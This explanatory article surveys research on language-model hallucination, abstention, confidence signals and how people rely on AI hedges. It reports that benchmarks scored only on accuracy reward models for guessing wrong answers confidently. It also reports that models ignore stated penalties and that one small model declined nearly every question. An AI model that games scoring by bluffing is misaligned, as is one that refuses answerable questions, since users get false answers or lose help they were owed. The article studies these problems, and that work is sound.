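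Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. If 70% of real text lay above the line but only 60% of the model's output did, raising the probability of the statements above the line would improve the model's predictions. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, and a model that is calibrated in this sense has to invent birthdays. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because the model learns to use the phrase only as often as the text does. If 30% of the texts about obscure people give the birthday as unknown, the model will also give it as unknown 30% of the time and make up a date the other 70%.

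This is why Kalai and colleagues say that an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers intend, should be poorly calibrated. When it doesn't know a birthday, it should always answer "I don't know", even though real text nearly always gives a date. Its $\delta$ is then close to 1, so the theorem allows an error rate of zero.

The remark is about how well the model imitates text, so it doesn't conflict with wanting confidence scores that match how often answers are right. If a user insisted on a guess, the same model could name 14 March with a confidence of 0.3%. About one such guess in 365 would be right, so the score would be well calibrated. But calibrated scores alone don't prevent hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, has a calibration error of zero.

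### Why accuracy rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further and use benchmark scores to choose between versions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model scores highest by answering every question.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench marks answers out of ten. A response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a hallucination may still score higher than "I don't know".

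Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

GPT-5-mini had lower accuracy than o4-mini, although o4-mini made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only right answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had therefore scored lower because it declined to answer more often, not because it was less able to answer correctly.

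The comparison also gives a rough estimate of what GPT-5-mini lost by abstaining. Guessing added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, so only about one guess in ten was right. Abstaining was better for any user for whom a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

### Stating the penalty

A penalty for errors removes the incentive to guess. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs $L$ points. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is $p-(1-p)L$. This is above zero when

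$$p>t=\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold is 75%. At that confidence, three of every four answers are right on average, earning 3 points, and the wrong one loses 3. Penalties of 0, 1 and 9 give thresholds of 0%, 50% and 90%. This is Chow's rule with costs measured in units of the value of a right answer.

Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rules to each question, an approach they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

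The researchers tested this in February 2026 with four leading models of the time. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions with no mention of scoring, and again with instructions equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for errors. The researchers also added a simple consistency check, in which the model answered twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it replied "I don't know". When the instructions stated that errors carried no penalty, the model instead chose the better of its two answers.

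The table shows the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Penalty 0, unstated | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
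| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model, so a developer who cares about accuracy scores would leave it out. But the check also cut GPT-5's error rate (the first column minus the second) from 44% to 14%. For every 100 questions, it withheld 7 right answers and prevented 30 wrong ones.

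When the models were told the scoring rules, the check helped every model at every penalty, but it required running the model three times per question. Even without the check, stating the rules raised Claude's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was free to guess, and Grok's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.02 to 0.22.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have outscored them with zero. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores at these penalties.

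Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. Without a stated threshold, the developer has to choose the penalty for wrong answers or train the model to judge the stakes from the question. The stakes vary widely, since a made-up acronym may do little harm but a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is compatible with almost any threshold.

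### Progress and a misleading rate

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. It uses a penalty of 1, so its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the company introduced it in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By December 2026, the top score was 67, from Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

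The two scores come from different versions of the test. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than the difference between the two scores. Much of the improvement comes from greater knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, and would have scored 58 even if it had got all the others wrong.

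The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with an imaginary small model that has the same 8% rate but answers only 5% of the questions correctly.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Imaginary small model |
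|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 5% |
| Wrong | 12% | 8% |
| Declined or partly right | 9% | 87% |
| "Hallucination rate" | 57% | 8% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 62% |
| Net score | 67 | −3 |

The small model has a much lower hallucination rate because it declines most questions, but 62% of the answers it does give are wrong. This figure, called selective risk, is the relevant one for a user who gets an answer. Capable models can also have low hallucination rates, such as the 4% rates of two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

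Companies' own figures can be even harder to interpret. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, changed it to 2% within hours of the launch, and later changed it back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation barely described the test and didn't give the number of questions.

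### Training and prompting for abstention

Developers can train a model to abstain better by rewarding it for more than right answers. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, had a model state its confidence with each answer and rewarded it for being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. During training, they pooled 1,536 answers at a time and sorted them by confidence. Right answers earned points and wrong answers lost them, with larger amounts for more confident answers. In a pool of four, the amounts from least to most confident would be 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08, so an error in the most confident answer would lose about eight times as many points as one in the least confident.

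They compared this with two existing methods, one that rewards only right answers and one that also rewards calibration. All three methods started from Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. The table shows results on questions that require combining several facts.

| Training rewards | Calibration error | Accuracy on the most confident 10% | Accuracy on the most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
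| Right answers and calibration | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| Ranking | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The calibration-trained model was by far the best calibrated, but the ranking-trained model was better at choosing which questions to answer. To see why, Luo and colleagues looked at questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong. The calibration-trained model's confidence averaged 45% on right answers and 39% on wrong ones, too close for a threshold to separate them well. The ranking-trained model's confidence averaged 89% and 52%.

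Better ranking can't make up for missing knowledge. Luo and colleagues also tested the models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target of 75% accuracy among the answers given. The models got only 57% to 59% of all the questions right. To meet the target, the ranking-trained model could answer only about 38 of the 1,273 test questions (3%), and it got 30 of those right (79%). It withheld roughly 700 right answers along with the wrong ones. So few answers are also not enough to show that it would keep meeting the target.

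Prompting requires fewer resources because it doesn't change the model. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence, offered them points for right answers and for abstentions, and included principles in the prompt, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess, to measure how many of those questions it would have answered correctly. The table gives approximate results for GPT-5 mini per 100 questions, mostly about obscure facts, calculated from the reported rates.

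| Method | Right, given | Wrong, given | Right, withheld | Wrong, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45 | 52 | 0 | 3 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 26 | 45 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 9 | 35 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 8 | 35 |

Letting chatbots say "I don't know" prevented the most errors, but it also prevented more than half of the right answers. The best method depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, the plain question scores highest. At a penalty of 1, the confidence threshold scores highest, at about 20. At a penalty of 3, only the "I don't know" prompt scores above zero.

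I-CALM did better than a confidence threshold on the other two models in this test. One of them, a small Llama model, declined 99.8% of the questions when it was allowed to say "I don't know."

The models also didn't weigh the points as a rational test-taker would. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer and 0.4 for abstaining, and raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100. At the 100-point penalty, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. But the share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points reduced that share to 28.5%. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will follow a stated penalty, and have to test its behaviour.

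### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

A developer can also leave the decision to a separate program that blocks low-confidence answers, and use past questions to set its threshold. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe such a method:

1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in training, and run the model on them.
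2. Give each answer an uncertainty score and mark it right or wrong.
3. For each possible threshold, count the answers that would pass and the errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper limit for the true error rate, to allow for luck in the sample.
5. Choose the threshold that lets the most answers through while keeping this limit below the target.

The fourth step matters most when few answers pass. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure that no more than 5% of answers are wrong. Getting 50 out of 50 right isn't enough, because a system with a 5% error rate would do that about 8% of the time. The exact calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, requires 59 answers without an error. Hoeffding's bound, a simpler formula, requires 600.

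Trying many thresholds gives luck more chances. To correct for this, Zong and colleagues divided the 5% allowance for bad luck among 101 possible thresholds, which raises the requirement from 59 error-free answers to 149. They applied the method to GPT-5 mini, with one fifth of the questions for setting the threshold and the rest for testing it. These are the results for the version that offered points for abstaining but left out the principles:

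| Maximum error rate | Questions answered | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | – |
| 20% | 25% | 17% |
| 30% | 44% | 25% |
| 40% | 61% | 35% |

The actual error rates were below the targets, but the program left many questions unanswered. No threshold could guarantee an error rate of 10%, so the program blocked every answer.

A model that knows more can leave fewer questions unanswered and still stay within an error limit. Dong and Shinnou tested Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions. Without any filter, it got 8.8% wrong. It could answer 62% of the questions with a 5% error limit and nearly all with a 10% limit. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which got 16.3% wrong, they repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data. With a 5% limit, 34 of the splits had no acceptable threshold, and in the others the model answered an average of 24% of the questions.

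*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to approve or block a single answer. It does this instead of producing a prediction set, which is a list of candidate answers, because such lists typically include wrong ones.

Like other thresholds tuned on past cases, these don't need calibrated scores, but their guarantees hold only if future questions come from the same source as the test questions and the model and its settings stay the same. A chatbot that gets a software update or a new group of users therefore needs a new threshold. The developer must also fix the list of thresholds in advance or correct for choosing them afterwards. Dong and Shinnou's proof does this, but their experiments used a less strict procedure, so the proof doesn't fully cover their results.

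The guarantee also depends on how accurately the answers are marked. For the trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou's program counted an answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, so a sentence that matched the reference except for a wrong date might pass.

Finally, the guarantee applies to the average over all answered questions. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are about geography and 5% of those are wrong, while the other 10% are about drug doses and 55% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 10%, so the chatbot meets a 10% limit even though most of its answers about doses are wrong. A developer who wants to protect people who ask about doses needs a separate threshold for medical questions, and enough marked medical questions to set it.

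## What inside a language model leads it to decline

A program outside the model can block low-confidence answers after the model writes them, but models also decline on their own. GPT-5-mini did so on 63% of the SimpleQA questions. How developers grade answers affects how often models decline, but it doesn't explain why a trained model answers one question and declines another. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for the signals that lead to the decision, and tested whether the confidence a model reports reflects those signals.

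### Four signals of uncertainty

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Because the model calculates these probabilities anyway, obtaining them takes almost no extra computation. On a multiple-choice question they are easy to interpret, because the probability of the token "2" is the probability the model gives to option 2. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that in free text they mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. For example, a model that always gives the same date may still split its probability between "1932", "in 1932" and "the bridge opened in 1932".

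*Semantic entropy* ignores the wording and measures how much the meaning varies. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it to find false answers. A program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, which it tests by checking whether each implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

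$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers about the year a bridge opened. Six mean 1932, three mean 1930 and one means 1923. The semantic entropy, calculated over these three meanings, is 1.30 bits. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, divides 1.30 by 3.32 to get a score of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all ten answers meant 1932, the semantic entropy would be zero, even if the bridge had actually opened in 1930.

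Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only the hallucinations they call *confabulations*. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another attempt may well produce a different one.

The simplest signal to collect is *stated confidence*, which a user gets by asking the model how sure it is. This works even when the company running the model hides its token probabilities, but the number depends on how the user asks. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models to rate the same answers again with equivalent prompts. The ratings changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed an 80% threshold.

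The last signal comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing text. Researchers use questions with marked answers to train the probe to predict whether the model will be right.

| Signal | What it measures | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favours the words it wrote | Wrong answers with predictable wording |
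| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies between attempts | Wrong answers that the model repeats every time |
| Stated confidence | How the model rates its answer when asked | Wrong answers that the model rates highly |
| Probe | How far the activations resemble those behind past right answers | Errors on subjects unlike the training questions |

### The same wrong answer every time

Models repeat their errors often enough to matter. Meyer and colleagues asked their two models 100 trivia questions, and one model got nine wrong while the other got eight wrong. When the researchers generated three more answers to each question, all three matched the original error in four of the nine cases and two of the eight. Seventeen errors are too few to estimate a rate, but a system that relied on unanimous answers would have accepted six of them.

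Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied the problem in four small models. They used AUC to compare how well semantic entropy and a probe rank wrong answers as riskier than right ones. These are the results on trivia questions:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
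| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Neither method is always better. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero, so no entropy threshold could separate the right ones from the wrong ones. The probe gave these answers different scores, and often assigned a higher risk to the wrong ones.

Uncertainty scores with an AUC above 0.8 can still fail at the strict error limits a hospital might want. On biomedical questions, Phillips and colleagues could not get Ministral's error rate below 15% with entropy-based scores unless the system declined nearly every question. When they tuned the threshold to meet a strict limit on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions was well above that limit.

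To fix this, Phillips and colleagues combined the entropy score with the probe's estimate, using a small formula fitted to past answers. Averaged over the four models, the combination detected wrong answers better on all three sets of questions, and it usually brought actual error rates closer to the chosen limits. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on the hardest set, open-ended medical questions, where adding the probe did not reliably help the system meet its limits. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is often wrong. They fitted the formula to the same examples they had used to train the probe, which may make the combination look slightly better than it is.

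### Claude declines by default

Researchers can read all these signals, but the model may not use them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a replacement for part of the network out of 30 million *features*, many of which become active for one recognisable concept, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. For a given prompt, they then traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced its answer.

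The researchers tested Claude with questions about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. Claude wrote "Pickleball" when it only had to continue a sentence about his sport, but when asked as a chatbot which sport he plays, it apologised and said it had no definite record of him.

The difference came from a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format itself activates them, so Claude's default is to decline whatever the user asks. A second group, for unfamiliar names, strengthens the first and also seems to be active by default whenever a name appears. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress both groups, and Claude answers "Basketball". (Policy refusals start from other features, which respond to harmful requests.)

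This arrangement fails when Claude recognises a name but can't answer the question. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it declined. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to activate some of the features that had been active for Michael Jordan, though more weakly, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features.

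All of this describes the replacement network, which reproduces Claude imperfectly. To test it, the researchers went back to the original model and forced groups of features up or down:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Known-answer features up | Claude names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Known-answer features down | Claude sometimes gives a word such as "Underspecified" |
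| Jordan's sport | Unfamiliar-name features up | Claude still doesn't decline |
| Batson's paper | Known-answer features up | Claude invents an answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Known-answer features far down | Claude eventually declines |

The third result surprised the researchers because their account suggests that Claude should have declined. Most of the other changes worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. It also takes as given the network's attention patterns, which move information between words.

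*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) provides some independent support. It used a related technique to find internal signals for known and unknown names. Changing these signals could make a model decline questions about known people or invent facts about unknown ones. The researchers found the signals in a model before it had chat training, so chat training probably reused an existing mechanism.

### Steering a model's confidence

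Recognising a name is a crude form of confidence, and a few prompts can't show how generally confidence controls whether a model declines. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a four-phase study using 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each turned into a choice between four options. They analysed GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B, and excluded Llama 70B because it declined only 4% of the questions.

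In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer. The team recorded the probability of the chosen option and recalibrated it using another 1,000 questions. They also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Because the models couldn't yet decline, neither measure could simply reflect a decision to do so.

In the second phase, the models could also decline by choosing a fifth option. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything.

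Confidence from the first phase predicted which questions GPT-4o would decline. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily a search of Wikipedia turned up relevant text. The team used such data to calculate each model's *implicit threshold*, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer and to decline. The threshold was 77% for GPT-4o, 74% for DeepSeek, 67.5% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma. GPT-4o's figure is doubtful, because the published coefficients of a simpler fit, using only confidence, imply 56%. The prompt also encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no right option, although every question had one.

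These thresholds are gradual. DeepSeek's coefficients imply that, on a question of average difficulty, the model declines about 68% of the time at 60% confidence and about 30% of the time at 90%.

So far this is a correlation, and an unmeasured factor could affect both confidence and declining. The third phase therefore changed Gemma's internal state directly. The team took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favored its answer over declining and 25 on which it did so weakly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups didn't differ in accuracy. The team subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's to get a *steering vector*, a pattern it could add to or subtract from Gemma's activations just before Gemma answered.

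Gemma declined about 28% of 500 other questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The questions and the prompt stayed the same, so the steering must have caused the difference.

It's less clear that the vector changed only confidence. Gemma gave an average probability of 64% to its answer and 12% to declining in the high-confidence group, compared with 29% and 27% in the low-confidence group, so the vector may also contain a tendency to decline. The team estimated that 67% of the effect came from moving probability from the decline option to the answers, and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma chose whichever option had the highest probability, so that shift in probability is nearly the same as the decision itself. The experiment shows that an internal state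 controls declining, but this calculation can't establish that the state is only confidence.

In the fourth phase, the team changed the instructions instead of the activations, telling the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold between 0% and 100%. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, and first-phase confidence still predicted which questions they declined. They did not follow the instruction exactly. A model with 80% confidence should switch from answering to declining at a threshold of 80%, but GPT-4o switched at about 46%, Qwen at 67% and DeepSeek at 76%. Gemma hardly responded to the original prompt, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it decline most often at a threshold of 100%.

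### Why stated confidence adds information

Stated confidence was a poor predictor of whether the models were right, with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.60 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the recalibrated token probabilities. Yet in all four models, stated confidence helped predict whether the model would decline, even after controlling for the token probabilities.

To find out why, the team trained probes on Gemma's activations from just before it answered. The probes could partly predict both measures, including much of the information found in only one of them. Given the activations, neither measure helped much to predict the other. Both therefore seem to capture part of one richer internal state. The token probabilities show how strongly the model favours each option, while the stated rating also reflects how the model evaluates an answer it has already given.

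*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced that evaluation in Gemma. The model forms it just after finishing the answer, before processing the request for a rating, and stores it at the line break after the answer. When the researchers copied the activations at that line break from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The stored evaluation also contained information that the token probabilities lacked.

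### Training models to predict their accuracy

A model that uses its confidence to decide whether to answer can still answer wrongly if that confidence measures only how firmly it holds a belief. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, examined whether training can make confidence reflect whether an answer is correct. They trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

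Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but this figure comes from a probe rather than from confidence expressed in words, so the two are not fully comparable.

Yax and colleagues then checked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or merely *consistency*, which is high when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. For $M$ options whose probabilities have entropy $H$,

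$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is 0.88.

On unfamiliar medical topics, the confidence of the model Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions that it reliably got wrong, and never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even though the model did worse than that on many questions. In arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

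The likely reason is that the arithmetic test resembled the training data. The models had trained on easy addition and subtraction and on harder multiplication, and the test was easy multiplication. When models trained on arithmetic were given science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency instead. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer confidence came to consistency.

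Yax and colleagues compare the two signals, consistency and accuracy, to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can detect its own consistency on any question, but it learns its accuracy as an outside observer would, from a record of results in a particular subject. A false belief learned from the training text can be as firm as a true one, and the model may then have no internal sign that the belief is false.

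This also limits the probe of Phillips and colleagues. It could separate right answers from wrong ones among those with zero entropy, but it had learned from labelled questions of the same kind and might lose much of that ability on a new subject. Yax and colleagues studied only fairly small models answering without written reasoning, and larger models that reason first may behave differently.

### Does reported confidence describe the decision?

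In all four models that Kumaran, Daw and their team studied, stated confidence helped predict whether the model would decline to answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) supports this with a similar test on more sets of questions. The models in this study first answered and rated their confidence, then chose whether to pass the answer on to an imaginary user. The ratings were more closely related to that choice than to whether the answer was right.

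But the description is incomplete, because Gemma's activations before it answered still predicted whether it would decline, with an AUC of 0.77, after the DeepMind team removed what stated confidence and token probabilities could explain. The team doesn't know what this extra information is. It doesn't appear to be hidden knowledge of the right answer, because a probe trained to detect correctness didn't improve the prediction.

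Declining and stated confidence also seem to depend on different points in the text. Steering Gemma just before the answer changed how often it declined. In the study of stated confidence, steering at that point had no effect on the rating, but steering just after the answer changed it. The experiments used different questions and prompts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

A model may also report useful confidence but fail to act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 100, and the models declined about as often as before, even though their stated confidence was often informative. GPT-5 mini had responded just as weakly to a 100-point penalty in the I-CALM experiments. The models in the DeepMind study did respond to a threshold, perhaps because the prompt stated the threshold as a percentage. A model given a penalty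 has to work out the threshold itself.

A developer therefore can't infer from a stated confidence of 80% that the model would have declined at 60%. The developer would need to test separately when the model declines, using the real prompt and the kinds of questions users will ask.

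## What people do when they are shown an AI's doubt

Even an informative confidence score can fail to help, because the reader may ignore it, misread it or have no better answer. Researchers test this by showing people an AI's answers, with or without a sign of its uncertainty, and letting them make the final decision.

People may accept an AI's wrong outputs (*overreliance*) or reject its right ones (*underreliance*). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured these errors. They argue that trust ratings are a poor substitute for these measurements, since people may have to rely on a system they distrust, or may trust one simply because it agrees with them.

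Counting how often people agree with the AI isn't enough either. Suppose an AI gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and people accept 90% of both. If a warning lowers both rates to 60%, people accept 18 wrong answers instead of 27, but they also reject 28 right answers instead of 7. The warning has only made them trust all the answers less. A better warning would leave acceptance of right answers at 90% and cut acceptance of wrong ones to 40%. The difference between the two acceptance rates, which we can call the *acceptance gap*, is 50 points with the better warning and zero with the first.

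### Confidence as a number

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether someone in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, and made a prediction, which they could then keep or replace with the AI's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

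Half the participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated, and they drew cases evenly from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%.

Seeing the AI's confidence figures changed when people followed it. Participants who didn't see them took the AI's prediction about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw them took it much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemingly a little less often when it was below 60%. This happened even in groups that had to hand over the decision without seeing what the AI had predicted. But the final predictions were not significantly more accurate.

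Zhang and colleagues suggest that people struggled with the same cases as the AI. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time. The AI was right 75% of the time and was more accurate than participants in every confidence band. People had no better answer to offer when the AI's confidence was low. When it was high, they had usually made the same prediction already, so trusting the AI more could help them little.

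As in learning to defer, overruling the AI helps only on cases where the person is more likely to be right. The researchers tried to give some participants that advantage by hiding marital status from the AI and telling them it was hidden. This made no significant difference, but knowing marital status barely improved the AI's accuracy on ordinary cases, which was 83% without it and 84% with it.

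### Hedges in words

Chatbots can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions, and everyone could consult other sources. In one group, half the AI's answers included a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". The third saw no hedges.

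People who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the AI, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggests that they did better because they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The hedges made people more accurate even though the researchers had placed them at random, on right and wrong answers alike. This is probably because the AI's own accuracy was low. An AI that is right on half of a set of yes-or-no questions does no better than a coin toss, so almost any other source is an improvement. If people who look elsewhere are right 65% of the time, each answer they replace is 15 percentage points more likely to be right. If the AI were right 90% of the time, each replaced answer would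 be 25 points less likely to be right. The experiment therefore shows that hedges can protect people from a poor AI, but it does not show that people can use them to find the AI's errors.

The exact wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question that began with a particular phrase:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
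|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

These figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences may be due to chance. But the 40-point gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is unlikely to be. A developer who wants to convey 80% confidence in words would have to test the phrase on readers first.

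### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

Most answers contain no deliberate hedge, so readers have to judge them by how they are written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' judgements with the models' own probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people read a model's answer with its usual explanation and estimated the chance that it was right. The table shows the AUC for separating right from wrong answers.

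| Model and questions | Model's probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance (0.5), and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' probabilities therefore contained information that their explanations didn't convey. Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Developers train chatbots on the preferences of human raters, who tend to like long, detailed answers. A model that has committed to an answer may also write whatever text best supports it.

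In a second experiment, with 179 new participants, the researchers varied the hedging and the length of the explanations. Readers were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

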